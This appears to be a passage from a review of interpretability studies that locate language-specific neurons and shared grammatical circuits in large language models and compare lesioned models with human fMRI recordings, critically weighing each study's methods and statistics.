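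The advantage over older methods is smaller in a fairer comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, with equal numbers of neurons, the newer method's ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages was 4 to 8 times LAPE's, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times that of an improved entropy method. The improved method gives extra weight to neurons that are active very often in at least one language.

The intervention also favors the new method, which selects neurons whose values differ greatly between languages, so replacing those values with the average for other languages changes them a lot. This may do more than remove information. If later layers use these neurons to identify the language, they will process English text as if it were in another language, and predictions will get worse even if the model's knowledge of English is intact. Verma and colleagues saw something similar when their model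 switched from Hindi to English.

### Why Chinese looks easier to locate than English

In their audit of 17 models, Wu and colleagues selected Chinese and English neurons by gradient times activation, zeroed them, and measured the loss on other sentences. Zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons raised the loss on English significantly more than on Chinese in only five. In the other 12, the difference was not statistically significant.

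This does not have to mean that the models have Chinese neurons but no English ones. Chinese may just be more fragile. Suppose that every lesion has a specific effect s on its target language and that any lesion at all does an extra amount of harm f to Chinese. Then

Chinese selectivity = s + f

English selectivity = s − f

In Llama-3.1-70B, the two selectivities were 8.8 and −4.2. An s of 2.3 and an f of 6.5 would produce both values even if the neurons for both languages were equally specific. Adding the two selectivities cancels f, and the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. This result is the audit's best evidence that some neurons matter more for one language than for the other.

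In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by difference in activation. Chinese and English selectivity were each significant in seven of the nine, so English no longer looked harder to locate than Chinese. They had only 44 sentences per language, 12 of them for testing, so some of the non-significant results may reflect too little data. The audit included only Chinese and English, so it did not test whether the Chinese neurons also serve Japanese.

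### When training produces separate neurons

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, asked why languages have their own neurons at all when school subjects apparently do not. They studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 939,008 neurons in total. One comparison used four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The other used questions from four subject areas, such as biomedicine and the humanities. For each neuron they calculated

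share = average magnitude in one domain / sum of the averages in all four domains

A neuron with averages of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a share of 0.6 in the first domain. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.6 for one kind of text. No neuron had a share that high for a subject, although a simple classifier could use the models' activations to tell the subjects apart with over 85% accuracy.

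They then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each kind of text. They first set aside the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, which should prevent the kind of general breakdown that outliers cause. All figures here are relative to zeroing random neurons:

| Model | Rise in loss, same kind of text | Rise in loss, other kinds | Maths score without code neurons | Maths score without English neurons |
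|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.01 | −17.3 points | +1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.06 | −24.0 points | −13.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.01 | −16.0 points | −2.0 points |

These neurons were selected only by their activity, yet removing them did severe and highly selective damage. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 and the loss on English by 0.01. Activity can therefore predict causal effect well, at least when the lesion is large and the test is next-word prediction. Two per cent of Mistral-7B's neurons is about 9,200 for a single language, whereas Tang and colleagues' 1% covers all seven languages.

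The mathematics problems are in English, but the models relied more on their "code" neurons than on their "English" ones to solve them. The labels may therefore not fully describe what the neurons do, since a set selected with one kind of text can support an ability that the model also uses with other kinds of text.

Zeroing the neurons for one subject, such as biology, lowered accuracy on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate neurons form only where the training data already differ in their tokens. Chinese and code have few tokens in common, so training on one mostly changes different neurons from training on the other. Training on biology and physics questions keeps changing the same neurons because the questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar.

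This is plausible, but they only examined finished models and did not vary the training data. One of their supporting arguments is also weak. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the mathematics score by 10.0 points in Llama and 1.3 in Qwen and raised it by 0.7 in Mistral. They attribute this order to how much Chinese mathematics each model had presumably seen, but Qwen, a Chinese model, probably saw the most. The test also had only 150 problems, so 1.3 points is a difference of two answers. A direct test would train two small models on the same English text, but give the biology passages their own set of tokens in one of them. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, only that model should develop biology neurons.

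They also report that the sets for different kinds of text hardly overlap, with an intersection over union below 0.003. This is weak evidence of separate components, because a neuron's shares must add up to 1, so a high share in one domain rules out a high share in another. The sets for school subjects barely overlapped either, with a maximum of 0.016. The study also included no French or Japanese, so neurons shared by Spanish and French, or by Chinese and Japanese, could not appear in two sets.

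### Training only one language's neurons

Another way to test the neurons is to train them. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, used LAPE to find neurons for 12 languages with relatively little training data, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. They then trained only the weights that read into and write out of those neurons, on up to 100 million tokens per language. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 such weights. Georgian had 1,150 neurons, or 0.18% of the model, and Welsh had 6,020, or 0.92%. These are the average results for that model:

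| What they trained | All target-language tasks | Translation from English (FLORES) | Reading comprehension (Belebele) | General ability in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6 | 11.6 | 66.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole model | 11.9 | 9.3 | 21.2 | 25.5 |
| Random neurons | 29.9 | 15.8 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| The language's neurons | 33.0 | 16.6 | 66.8 | 63.0 |

The advantage of training the language's neurons over full fine-tuning means little here, because full fine-tuning damaged the model so badly that its reading comprehension score ended up below the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison with random neurons is more useful. Training either set of neurons led to about equally good translation, and the random set scored slightly higher in one of the four translation tests. Nearly all of the difference comes from reading comprehension and topic classification, where training random neurons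 lowered the scores and training the language's neurons did not.

So the main benefit of choosing these neurons was that the model forgot less. LAPE is well suited to this because the effect of changing a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. If a Maltese neuron is close to zero on English text, its outgoing weights can change a great deal with little effect on the model's English. This is true whether or not the model's existing Maltese depends on the neuron, so the result is compatible with Le and Li's finding that zeroing LAPE neurons does little harm.

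Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, got a different result when they compared ways of choosing which weights to train in RoBERTa-base. On four English tasks, such as judging film reviews and finding names in text, training randomly chosen weights gave an average score of 93.0, compared with 93.1 for the best selection method and 94.3 for training the whole model. Elaborate selection methods clearly beat random choice only when very few weights were trained.

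One difference is the learning rate. Ploner and Akbik searched for the best rate for each method. For film reviews, it was 0.007 for random weights, 70 times the best rate for the weights with the largest gradients (0.0001). Gurgurov and colleagues used 0.0001 for both of their sets, and a poorly chosen rate can make a random set perform worse than it could. But their random neurons already learned to translate, so a higher rate would probably not have helped much and might have increased the forgetting, which a lower rate might have reduced.

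The two studies also measure different things. Ploner and Akbik's main comparison measures only how well the model does the new task, and on that measure Gurgurov and colleagues' random neurons also did nearly as well as the selected ones. When Ploner and Akbik tested how much of its earlier ability the model had kept, careful selection did worse than random choice. The model's score at filling in missing words fell by 0.116 after training the weights with the largest gradients for the new task and by 0.068 after training random ones. Weights with large gradients for film reviews may well be important for other English text, whereas LAPE picks neurons that are seldom active in most other languages.

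The neurons' position may also matter. Most of the language neurons in Gurgurov and colleagues' study were in the later layers, while the random ones were spread evenly through the model. Training random neurons may have disrupted middle layers that are necessary for comprehension in any language. Drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the language neurons, and giving each set its own learning rate, would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

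## Whether different grammatical tasks use the same components

If a model has a single region that serves language rather than other abilities, two grammatical tasks should share many of the model's components, while a grammatical task and a reasoning task should share few. Researchers can test this by locating the components for each task separately and comparing them. Hanna and colleagues did so with circuits, which are small sets of connected components that reproduce a model's behaviour on one task. They found hardly more sharing between two grammatical tasks than between grammar and reasoning. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* used the localizer's t-test and found that different types of agreement relied on the same units.

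### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

A circuit study treats a transformer as a network of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each component reads the sum of what earlier components have added to the residual stream, so every component is connected to every later one. The goal is to find the few connections that affect a given task.

Take the input "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb such as "are". The altered input, "The key on the cabinet", calls for "is". The model's score is the total probability it gives to plural verbs minus the total it gives to singular ones. Hanna and colleagues used 500 examples per task and proceeded as follows:

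1. Run the model on both inputs and save the output of every component.
2. For each connection, estimate how much the score would change if the connection carried its value from the altered input. The estimate multiplies the change in activation by a gradient, so nobody has to test the connections one at a time.
3. Rank the connections by the size of this effect, whether they help or hinder the right answer.
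4. Keep the top n connections and run the model on the original input, with every other connection carrying its value from the altered input.
5. Find the smallest n that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance.

They define the recovered performance, which they call faithfulness, as

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on altered input) / (full model's score − score on altered input)

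Suppose the full model scores 0.6 on the original input and −0.5 on the altered one. A circuit that scores 0.44 has a faithfulness of 0.94 / 1.10, or about 85%, so it just passes.

This procedure avoids the main problem with zeroing, because every value comes from the model's normal operation on a very similar sentence. It also tests sufficiency, but only in a limited sense, because the rest of the model is still running on a sentence that differs by one word. Anything the model does identically for "key" and "keys", such as working out that a verb should come soon, has no estimated effect and stays outside the circuit. The circuit therefore contains only the components that carry the difference between singular and plural, which are far fewer than the model needs to process the sentence.

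### Five models and ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues found circuits in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. Five of their tasks test formal competence (getting the form of language right) and five test functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation).

| Task | Type | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Formal | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |
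| Pronoun gender | Formal | "Maria said that" | "she" |
| Negative polarity | Formal | "The customer that the managers liked has" | "never", not "ever" |
| Word categories | Formal | "Roses are a type of" | "flower" |
| Plurals of invented words | Formal | One "trult", then two | "trults" |
| Indirect object | Functional | Alice and Bob are in a store, and Alice gives a bottle to | "Bob" |
| Entity tracking | Functional | What is in Box F, after a list of boxes | "apple" |
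| Coloured objects | Functional | The colour of the textbook, after a list of objects | "orange" |
| Greater than | Functional | A war that lasted from 1842 to 18.. | 43 to 99 |
| Capitals | Functional | "France, whose capital," | "Paris" |

They also ran the capitals task in reverse, giving the capital and asking for the country. The circuits were small. Averaged over the five models, they ranged from 0.71% of a model's connections for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for coloured objects.

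The median overlap between circuits, measured by intersection over union, was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional and mixed pairs. Nearly all the overlaps were significantly larger than those of randomly drawn circuits. If there were a language region, formal tasks should overlap clearly more with each other than other pairs do, but the difference was small. The clearest groups were of functional tasks. The two capitals tasks had an overlap of 0.43, and the indirect-object, entity-tracking and coloured-objects tasks, which all require keeping track of who or what is where, averaged 0.27.

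The numbers are so low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the coloured-objects circuit contained the whole agreement circuit, their intersection over union would be only 0.71 / 3.00, or 0.24.

The circuit for a functional task presented in words might include a formal circuit, since the model has to read the question. This would raise the overlap between the two groups and could hide a real separation. Hanna and colleagues checked what share of each formal circuit lies inside each functional one. Small circuits, such as the one for agreement, were largely contained in most others, but the larger ones for negative polarity and word categories were not. They then tested Llama-3 8B on two tasks without sentences: sums such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones, so reading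 the question explains little of the overlap.

Feed-forward blocks account for some of what all tasks share. Every feed-forward block was part of every circuit, and most of the connections common to all circuits ran from one feed-forward block to another, throughout the depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues call this a backbone and consider it the main source of overlap. Yet when they excluded it, the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, while the circuits shrank by half or more. (They must have removed more than the connections found in every circuit, because half of the coloured-objects circuit is larger than the whole agreement circuit.)

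### When one task's circuit runs another task

The second comparison measures how faithful one task's circuit is on another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but between a formal and a functional task it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks formed one cluster, separate from the functional tasks. The separation was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single coordinates of the components' outputs.

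Low overlap and better performance within a group can both be true because overlap counts all connections equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each one matters. Formal tasks may share only a few connections, but important ones. For example, if two circuits have ten connections each and share two, their intersection over union is 2/18, or 0.11, whichever two they share. If each shared connection supplies 6% of the performance on the second task, and the contributions add up, the first circuit has a faithfulness of 12% on that task. If each supplies 0.5%, the faithfulness is 1%.

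This result is the study's best evidence for a separate set of mechanisms for grammar, but the effect is small. A circuit that recovers at least 85% of performance on its own task typically recovers 11% on another formal task, far less than we would expect if the tasks shared one mechanism. Some of that 11% may also reflect how models handle number rather than grammar in general, since the agreement and invented-plurals tasks both depend on the difference between singular and plural. Hanna and colleagues add that a circuit can score well on another task partly because it leaves out connections that favour the wrong answer. They did not vary the 85% threshold, and some functional circuits come from models that often fail the task. OLMo, for example, got only 42% of the entity-tracking questions right.

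### Units shared between types of agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared units instead of connections. Their seven models were GPT2-XL, Llama-3.2-3B, Falcon3-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B. For each of BLiMP's 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the top 1% of units by the contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then measured what percentage of these units each pair of phenomena shares. Two random sets would share 1% of their units.

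BLiMP sorts the phenomena into 12 categories, three of which concern agreement. These are the average percentages of shared units:

| Category | With phenomena in the same category | With other types of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this cat", not "this cats") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb ("the cat sleeps") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("she saw herself") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

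The types of agreement share roughly three times as many units with one another as with the rest of grammar. In several other categories, phenomena share few units even with one another. Phenomena involving quantifiers share an average of 2.1% of their units with one another, less than the 3.0% they share with phenomena from other categories. The benchmark may be partly responsible, because its categories are based on linguistic theory rather than evidence from models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, criticises BLiMP for combining unlike cases into single scores.

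The figure of 68.9% is weaker evidence that different grammatical tasks share components than it seems, because several of the determiner-noun phenomena are variants of one test. The two with the highest overlap, 86.1%, differ only in whether the error comes from changing the noun or the determiner. Units selected from two halves of the same phenomenon usually overlap about as much.

A control for word meaning also weakens the case that the shared units are specific to agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no grammatical rule. On average, 13.3% of the agreement units also distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. That is close to the 15.3% that pronoun agreement shares with other agreement, and well above the 6–8% that agreement shares with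 other grammar. The researchers conclude that agreement units mainly respond to grammar, because different types of agreement share somewhat more than 13.3% of their units. But a random substitute often makes a sentence odd, so some agreement units may respond to any unexpected word.

Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 20.9% in Gemma and 12.7% in Mistral, but by only 0.8% in DeepSeek and 3.9–5.5% in the other four models. Each test zeroed the units selected for one phenomenon and measured accuracy on that same phenomenon. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether zeroing the units for subject-verb agreement also affects determiner-noun agreement, so they have shown that the two phenomena activate some of the same units, but not that both depend on them.

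The researchers also searched the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Units for agreement were mostly in feed-forward outputs, while units for negative polarity and filler-gap sentences were mostly in attention outputs. (In a filler-gap sentence, such as "What did the cat eat?", a question word stands for something missing later on.) The researchers suggest that feed-forward blocks handle relations between nearby words and attention handles distant ones.

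*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this with a causal test. When researchers scaled the activations of several attention heads in Pythia 1B, BLiMP scores for subject-verb agreement improved only on sentences in which a phrase or clause with a distracting noun separates the subject from the verb. Even subject-verb agreement may therefore rely on different parts of the model depending on the sentence.

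### Agreement in other languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ran the localizer on Russian and Chinese benchmarks in Gemma-3-4B. Russian agreement phenomena shared 10.0% of their units with English agreement phenomena on average, and Chinese ones shared 2.2%. Both figures are much lower than the overlap within a typical English agreement category, so many of these units seem to be "language-specific" in the second sense, serving one language rather than another.

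The Chinese data hardly support the paper's claim that different types of agreement share units in all three languages. The three Chinese agreement categories share 0.5–2.5% of their units with one another, about as much as with other Chinese grammar. The Russian data fit the claim better, with 22–26% shared between types of agreement and 16–19% with other grammar. Chinese may have little agreement of the English kind. For example, one of the Chinese categories concerns classifiers, the words that link a number to a noun, and the right classifier depends on properties such as the shape of the thing counted or whether it is alive.

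In a larger test, Kryvosheieva and colleagues located the units for subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 71.8% of them, and Tamil and Breton shared none. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units, though the rank correlation was moderate (0.46 across 1,586 pairs). Shared vocabulary could explain part of this correlation, as it could for the Fudan group's single-language regions. Serbo-Croatian and Czech, for example, have many similar words.

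### How far the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects overlap:

| | Hanna and colleagues | Kryvosheieva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Connections between components | Units of the residual stream |
| How they select | Estimated effect on the answer | Reliable difference in activation |
| Size of each set | Smallest that recovers 85% of performance | Always 1% |
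| Altered input | Calls for a different answer | Breaks a grammatical rule |
| Tasks | Five formal and five functional | 67 grammatical phenomena, no reasoning |

Two grammatical phenomena can share units without sharing connections. For example, an attention head in layer 10 might detect errors in subject-verb agreement and a feed-forward block in layer 12 might detect errors in determiner-noun agreement, with both writing to coordinate 300 of the residual stream. The two phenomena would then share a unit after layer 12, and again after each later layer that leaves the coordinate unchanged, but a circuit study would find two different components. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hanna and colleagues also found little overlap when they compared single coordinates of the components' outputs.

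Selecting a fixed 1% of units can also include units that a phenomenon doesn't depend on. If a phenomenon depends on only 200 units, the localizer still selects over 1,300 in Mistral-7B, and the extra units may respond weakly to many kinds of error. A minimal circuit leaves out most such units.

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks range from verb agreement to knowing that a rose is a flower, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues also find little sharing across comparably varied phenomena. In Gemma, the model with the most widely shared units, no unit was selected for more than 52 of the 67 phenomena, and they conclude that models have no general-purpose units for syntax. Even their positive result would look modest by Hanna and colleagues' measure, because two equally large sets that share 23% of their units have an intersection over union of 0.13, within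 the range that Hanna and colleagues treat as low.

Findings differ somewhat on which grammatical tasks use the same components. Hanna and colleagues' agreement circuit clusters by overlap with their circuits for invented plurals and negative polarity. In the localizer study, however, the units for agreement are mainly in late feed-forward outputs, while those for negative polarity are mainly in early attention outputs.

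Neither study rules out a general language region, because both use pairs of nearly identical sentences. A component that builds sentence structure in the same way whether the sentence is grammatical or ungrammatical, singular or plural, would have similar activations on both members of a pair, so both methods would miss it. The original contrast between sentences and non-words could detect such a component, although it also picks up many other differences. The two studies do provide evidence against a region in which the same few components handle every grammatical task.

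### Sharing between theory of mind and pragmatics

Tsvilodub and colleagues selected units for one ability and measured the damage to another, a kind of test missing from the agreement study. They selected units for theory of mind and also tested the models on pragmatics, which includes understanding irony and indirect requests. Both are functional abilities, so the results show how much two related abilities outside grammar might share.

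Zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on pragmatics by 0.30 on the scale of the statistical model, about as much as on theory of mind. But as with theory of mind, zeroing the control units lowered performance nearly as much, with a difference of only 0.07.

The averages hide large differences between the eight ways of choosing units. Units chosen with stories about economic games did far more damage than their controls, by 0.50 for pragmatics and 0.49 for theory of mind. Units chosen with stories about beliefs and desires also did more damage than controls. The remaining five did not, including the units chosen with stories about irony and deception, which should have mattered most for pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this result puzzling. It suggests that a unit's response to irony is a poor guide to whether the model needs that unit to understand irony.

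They also checked whether the chosen units respond the same way to new stories. They selected units using 90% of the stories, tested for a significant difference in activation on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times. The difference was significant in at least eight rounds for the ordinary selections, but in only five to seven for the strict ones, which require a unit to pass every comparison. This shows that the responses generalise to similar stories, but not that each round selects the same units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether selection is consistent for grammar by comparing the units chosen from two halves of their sentences.

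The location of the selected units also depended on the kind of story used to select them. In the Qwen-2.5 models, units selected with stories about irony and deception were concentrated in the last layers, while those selected with stories about beliefs and desires were in the middle and late layers. So even if the set of units is fairly stable for one type of stimulus, other sets could also be called "theory of mind" units.

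The study does not directly count the units that the two abilities share. It could have compared the units chosen with beliefs and desires to those chosen with irony and deception, but it reports only the damage from zeroing each set. Similar damage to both abilities may also come from broader harm, such as that to entity tracking, although analogical reasoning was less consistently affected.

As further evidence for sharing, the study reports a correlation of 0.68 between accuracy on theory of mind and accuracy on pragmatics across 48 models. Accuracy on theory of mind also predicted accuracy on pragmatics better than scores on two general language tests did. But models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, whether or not the tasks use the same parts. *The Grammar of Transformers* describes the same pattern within grammar, where models rank in nearly the same order on all of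 BLiMP's categories, including those for which Kryvosheieva and colleagues found almost no shared units.

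## Comparisons with recordings of the human brain

Both approaches have also drawn support from brain recordings. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a few localized units predict activity in the human language network better than random units do. Cui and colleagues found that a model without its core region predicts brain activity much worse than the intact model. These results could be taken as evidence that both methods found the parts of the model that handle language, since the brain's language network is known to serve language rather than other abilities.

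### How an encoding model works

Researchers measure the match between a language model and the brain with an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from the language model's activations. People read or hear a text in a scanner, and the language model processes the same text. For each voxel or brain region, the regression looks for the weighted sum of activations that comes closest to the recorded response:

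predicted response = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are activations and b₀ to bₙ are coefficients. Only the coefficients are fitted, and the language model stays as it is. With hundreds of activations and only a few hundred recorded responses, an ordinary regression would mostly fit noise. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²)

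where a larger λ keeps the coefficients smaller.

The test uses recordings that were not used in the fitting, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. If the actual responses to four sentences are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the predictions are 2, 1, 4 and 3, the correlation is 0.6. Its square, 36%, is the share of the variation that a linear relationship accounts for. Real scores are much lower, partly because the recordings contain noise that no model could predict. Some studies therefore divide the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best possible score.

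### Localized units and the language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues used two collections of fMRI recordings to compare language units with three random sets of the same size in ten models. In Pereira2018, 15 people read short passages one sentence at a time, with 384 sentences in one experiment and 243 in the other. In Tuckute2024, five people read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences, and the dataset contains one average response of the language network to each sentence. The noise ceiling for that average is 0.56.

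A chart shows the correlations, and the differences are tested by shuffling the labels 10,000 times. A p-value below 0.05 means that shuffling would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Share of units used | Units in LLaMA-2-7B | p-value, Pereira2018 | p-value, Tuckute2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125% | 40 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.0625% | 81 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 0.125% | 163 | 0.138 | below 0.001 |
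| 0.25% | 327 | 0.548 | 0.013 |
| 0.5% | 655 | 0.195 | 0.169 |
| 1% | 1,310 | 0.084 | 0.458 |

The language units predicted the brain recordings significantly better than random units at the two smallest set sizes on Pereira2018 and at the four smallest on Tuckute2024. At 1%, the size that AlKhamissi and colleagues use for a model's "language network", they did not differ significantly from random units on either dataset. Yet zeroing the same 1% ruined the models' grammar, while zeroing a random 1% hardly affected it.

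The advantage probably shrinks because information in a model is spread across many units. A regression with 40 random units may miss a feature that the brain responds to, but a regression with 1,310 can usually recover it from many units that each carry a little of it. Language units also add less as the set grows if many of them are the same coordinate counted at successive layers.

### Simple features that predict the brain

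A high score does not require much understanding of language. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT2-XL, one of the ten models, with a simple regression on the Pereira2018 recordings. The regression used only the length of each sentence, its position in the passage, and a fixed vector for each content word. These features accounted for 81% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 90% in the other. For an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights, length and position alone accounted for nearly all of what the model explained.

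Feghhi and colleagues also found a serious flaw in earlier studies, which had put sentences from the same passage into both the fitting and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are similar. With this kind of split, a model with no linguistic information, only information about which recordings were close together in time, outperformed GPT2-XL. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping all sentences from a passage in the same set.

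Sentence length and position could still explain some of the result on Pereira2018. They are a less likely explanation on Tuckute2024, where every sentence has six words and each participant saw the sentences in a different order. The advantage of the language units also held over a wider range of sizes on Tuckute2024, so that result is stronger evidence. Word meaning and frequency could still be responsible. A further test could give the regression these simple features first, then check whether language units improve the prediction more than random units do.

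### Brain prediction without the core region

Cui and colleagues took two sizes each of LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral and fine-tuned each model separately on English, Chinese and French books, including *Jane Eyre*, *Dream of the Red Chamber* and *Les Misérables*. They then summed each weight's importance scores over the three languages and zeroed the 1% of weights with the highest totals in each component of each layer.

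The brain recordings came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their native language: 49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. For each two-second scan, Cui and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over the words spoken in that time. They shifted the result by four seconds because blood flow lags behind neural activity. They then fitted a ridge regression for each voxel on eight of the nine runs and tested it on the remaining run, using each run as the test once.

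Zeroing the core region lowered the correlation by 60.32% on average across the brain. The loss was larger for English and Chinese than for French. If a voxel's correlation was 0.10, a typical loss would lower it to 0.04 and the explained variance from 1% to 0.16%.

Zeroing the core region also wrecked the model, so this result does not show that the region has a special relation to the brain. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose to about 3.8 million, and its final layer hardly distinguished the three languages any more. Cui and colleagues also trained classifiers to read four properties of a sentence from the model's activations. Accuracy fell most for two structural properties, one of which was the sequence of main phrases, but it also fell for the number of words. A model in this state would probably predict any human response to the story badly, whatever function the zeroed weights had served.

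It may be surprising that a model that predicts text worse than random guessing kept about 40% of its correlation with the brain recordings. The regression needs only some activations that vary regularly with the story, and even a badly damaged model can have those.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give two replies. They also zeroed random weights, which should show the effect of merely removing parameters, and they found that the losses from the core lesion were concentrated in the brain's language areas. They write that this makes a purely general breakdown less plausible but does not rule it out.

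Neither reply is strong. The random lesion matches the core lesion in the number of weights but probably not in damage, since removing a random 1% hardly changed perplexity in the Fudan group's experiments. The intact models also predicted the language areas best, so the correlation could fall further there. Suppose the correlation is 0.20 in a language area and 0.05 elsewhere, and the lesion removes 60% of both. The losses are then 0.12 and 0.03, so a map of the losses would single out the language area even though the lesion had harmed prediction in the same proportion everywhere. Mapping the proportional loss would help to distinguish this uniform harm from harm specific to the language areas.

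Cui and colleagues say that two more informative controls are missing: lesions of increasing size, and lesions of different weights that harm text prediction equally. If removing the core region still made predictions of brain recordings less accurate than a random lesion that harmed text prediction equally, a general breakdown of the model could not explain the difference.

It is also unclear what kind of information the lesion removed. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same recordings with mBERT, a small multilingual model, and FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. FastText predicted brain activity at least as well as mBERT in all three languages. A good score on these recordings therefore does not require grammar, because FastText cannot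 represent how the words of a sentence combine.

Context did help in some brain regions. In English, mBERT's last layer explained variation that its input vectors did not in 46 of 416 regions, and the reverse was true in none. mBERT saw only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, and the story has simple grammar. Larger models with more context, like those of Cui and colleagues, might benefit more from context. Still, the core lesion could have lowered the score largely by scrambling information about individual words.

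### Lesions for one language

Cui and colleagues also lesioned weights that were "language-specific" in the second sense, serving one language rather than another. For each language, they zeroed the 1% of weights that were important for it relative to the other two. In the Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, each lesion mainly weakened the prediction of brain activity in native speakers of the matching language. The English and French lesions also each affected speakers of the other language more than Chinese speakers, while the Chinese lesion had little effect on the other two groups. All these effects were smaller than those of the core lesion.

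A general breakdown of the models would not explain this result well, because the models still worked and the harm depended on the language. But the result is only weak evidence about the listeners' brains. Every participant heard the story only in their native language, and the encoding model for Chinese listeners used activations on the Chinese text. A lesion that distorts a model's processing of Chinese will make those activations worse predictors, even if Chinese and English speakers' brains process language in the same way. Cui and colleagues suggest testing bilinguals. If the same person heard both versions, a difference between the lesions' effects could not come from a difference between groups of people.

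Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, found a similar pattern without any lesions. They compared LLaMA-2-7B with Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture and size but learned mostly from Chinese text. These are the correlations with the same recordings, as a share of the noise ceiling:

| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
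|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (about 90% English training text) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B (about 55% Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Each model best predicted the brain recordings of people who spoke its main training language. A single-language lesion may therefore have the same kind of effect as less training in that language. A Chinese lesion, for example, makes the model worse at Chinese, and so worse at predicting the brain recordings of people listening to Chinese.

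The size of these scores depends heavily on the analysis. For mBERT in English, Guo and colleagues report a raw correlation of 0.17, averaged within language areas. Yang and colleagues used the same model and recordings but averaged over large brain networks, and found no more than 0.04. The difference in brain areas probably explains part of the gap. When comparing these studies, the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size.

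Cui and colleagues' brain maps for single languages have a related limitation. The team rescaled each lesion's effects to run from 0 to 1 before comparing the lesions, so a lesion whose largest effect is tiny looks as strong at its peak as one whose largest effect is ten times the size. The maps show where a lesion has more effect relative to the others, but not how large that effect is.

### What a match to the brain can add

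A match to brain recordings is evidence about what information a part of a model carries. It helps answer the objection that the localizer may select units that only distinguish whole words from fragments of non-words. The recordings that AlKhamissi and colleagues used were made with real sentences and no lists of non-words. A unit that detects fragments could still improve the match a little, because rare words split into more tokens, but the advantage of the top few dozen units suggests that they also carry information that varies between ordinary sentences.

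The language units' ability to predict activity in the brain's language network is not evidence that they are specific to language in the first sense, serving language rather than other abilities. Damage to the brain's network can spare arithmetic and reasoning, which is evidence that the network is specific in this sense. Sentence length also predicts the network's activity, and a model may need the same units for arithmetic. Stronger evidence would be that the language units predict the language network better than random units do, but have no such advantage for other brain networks in the same people. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested only the language network.

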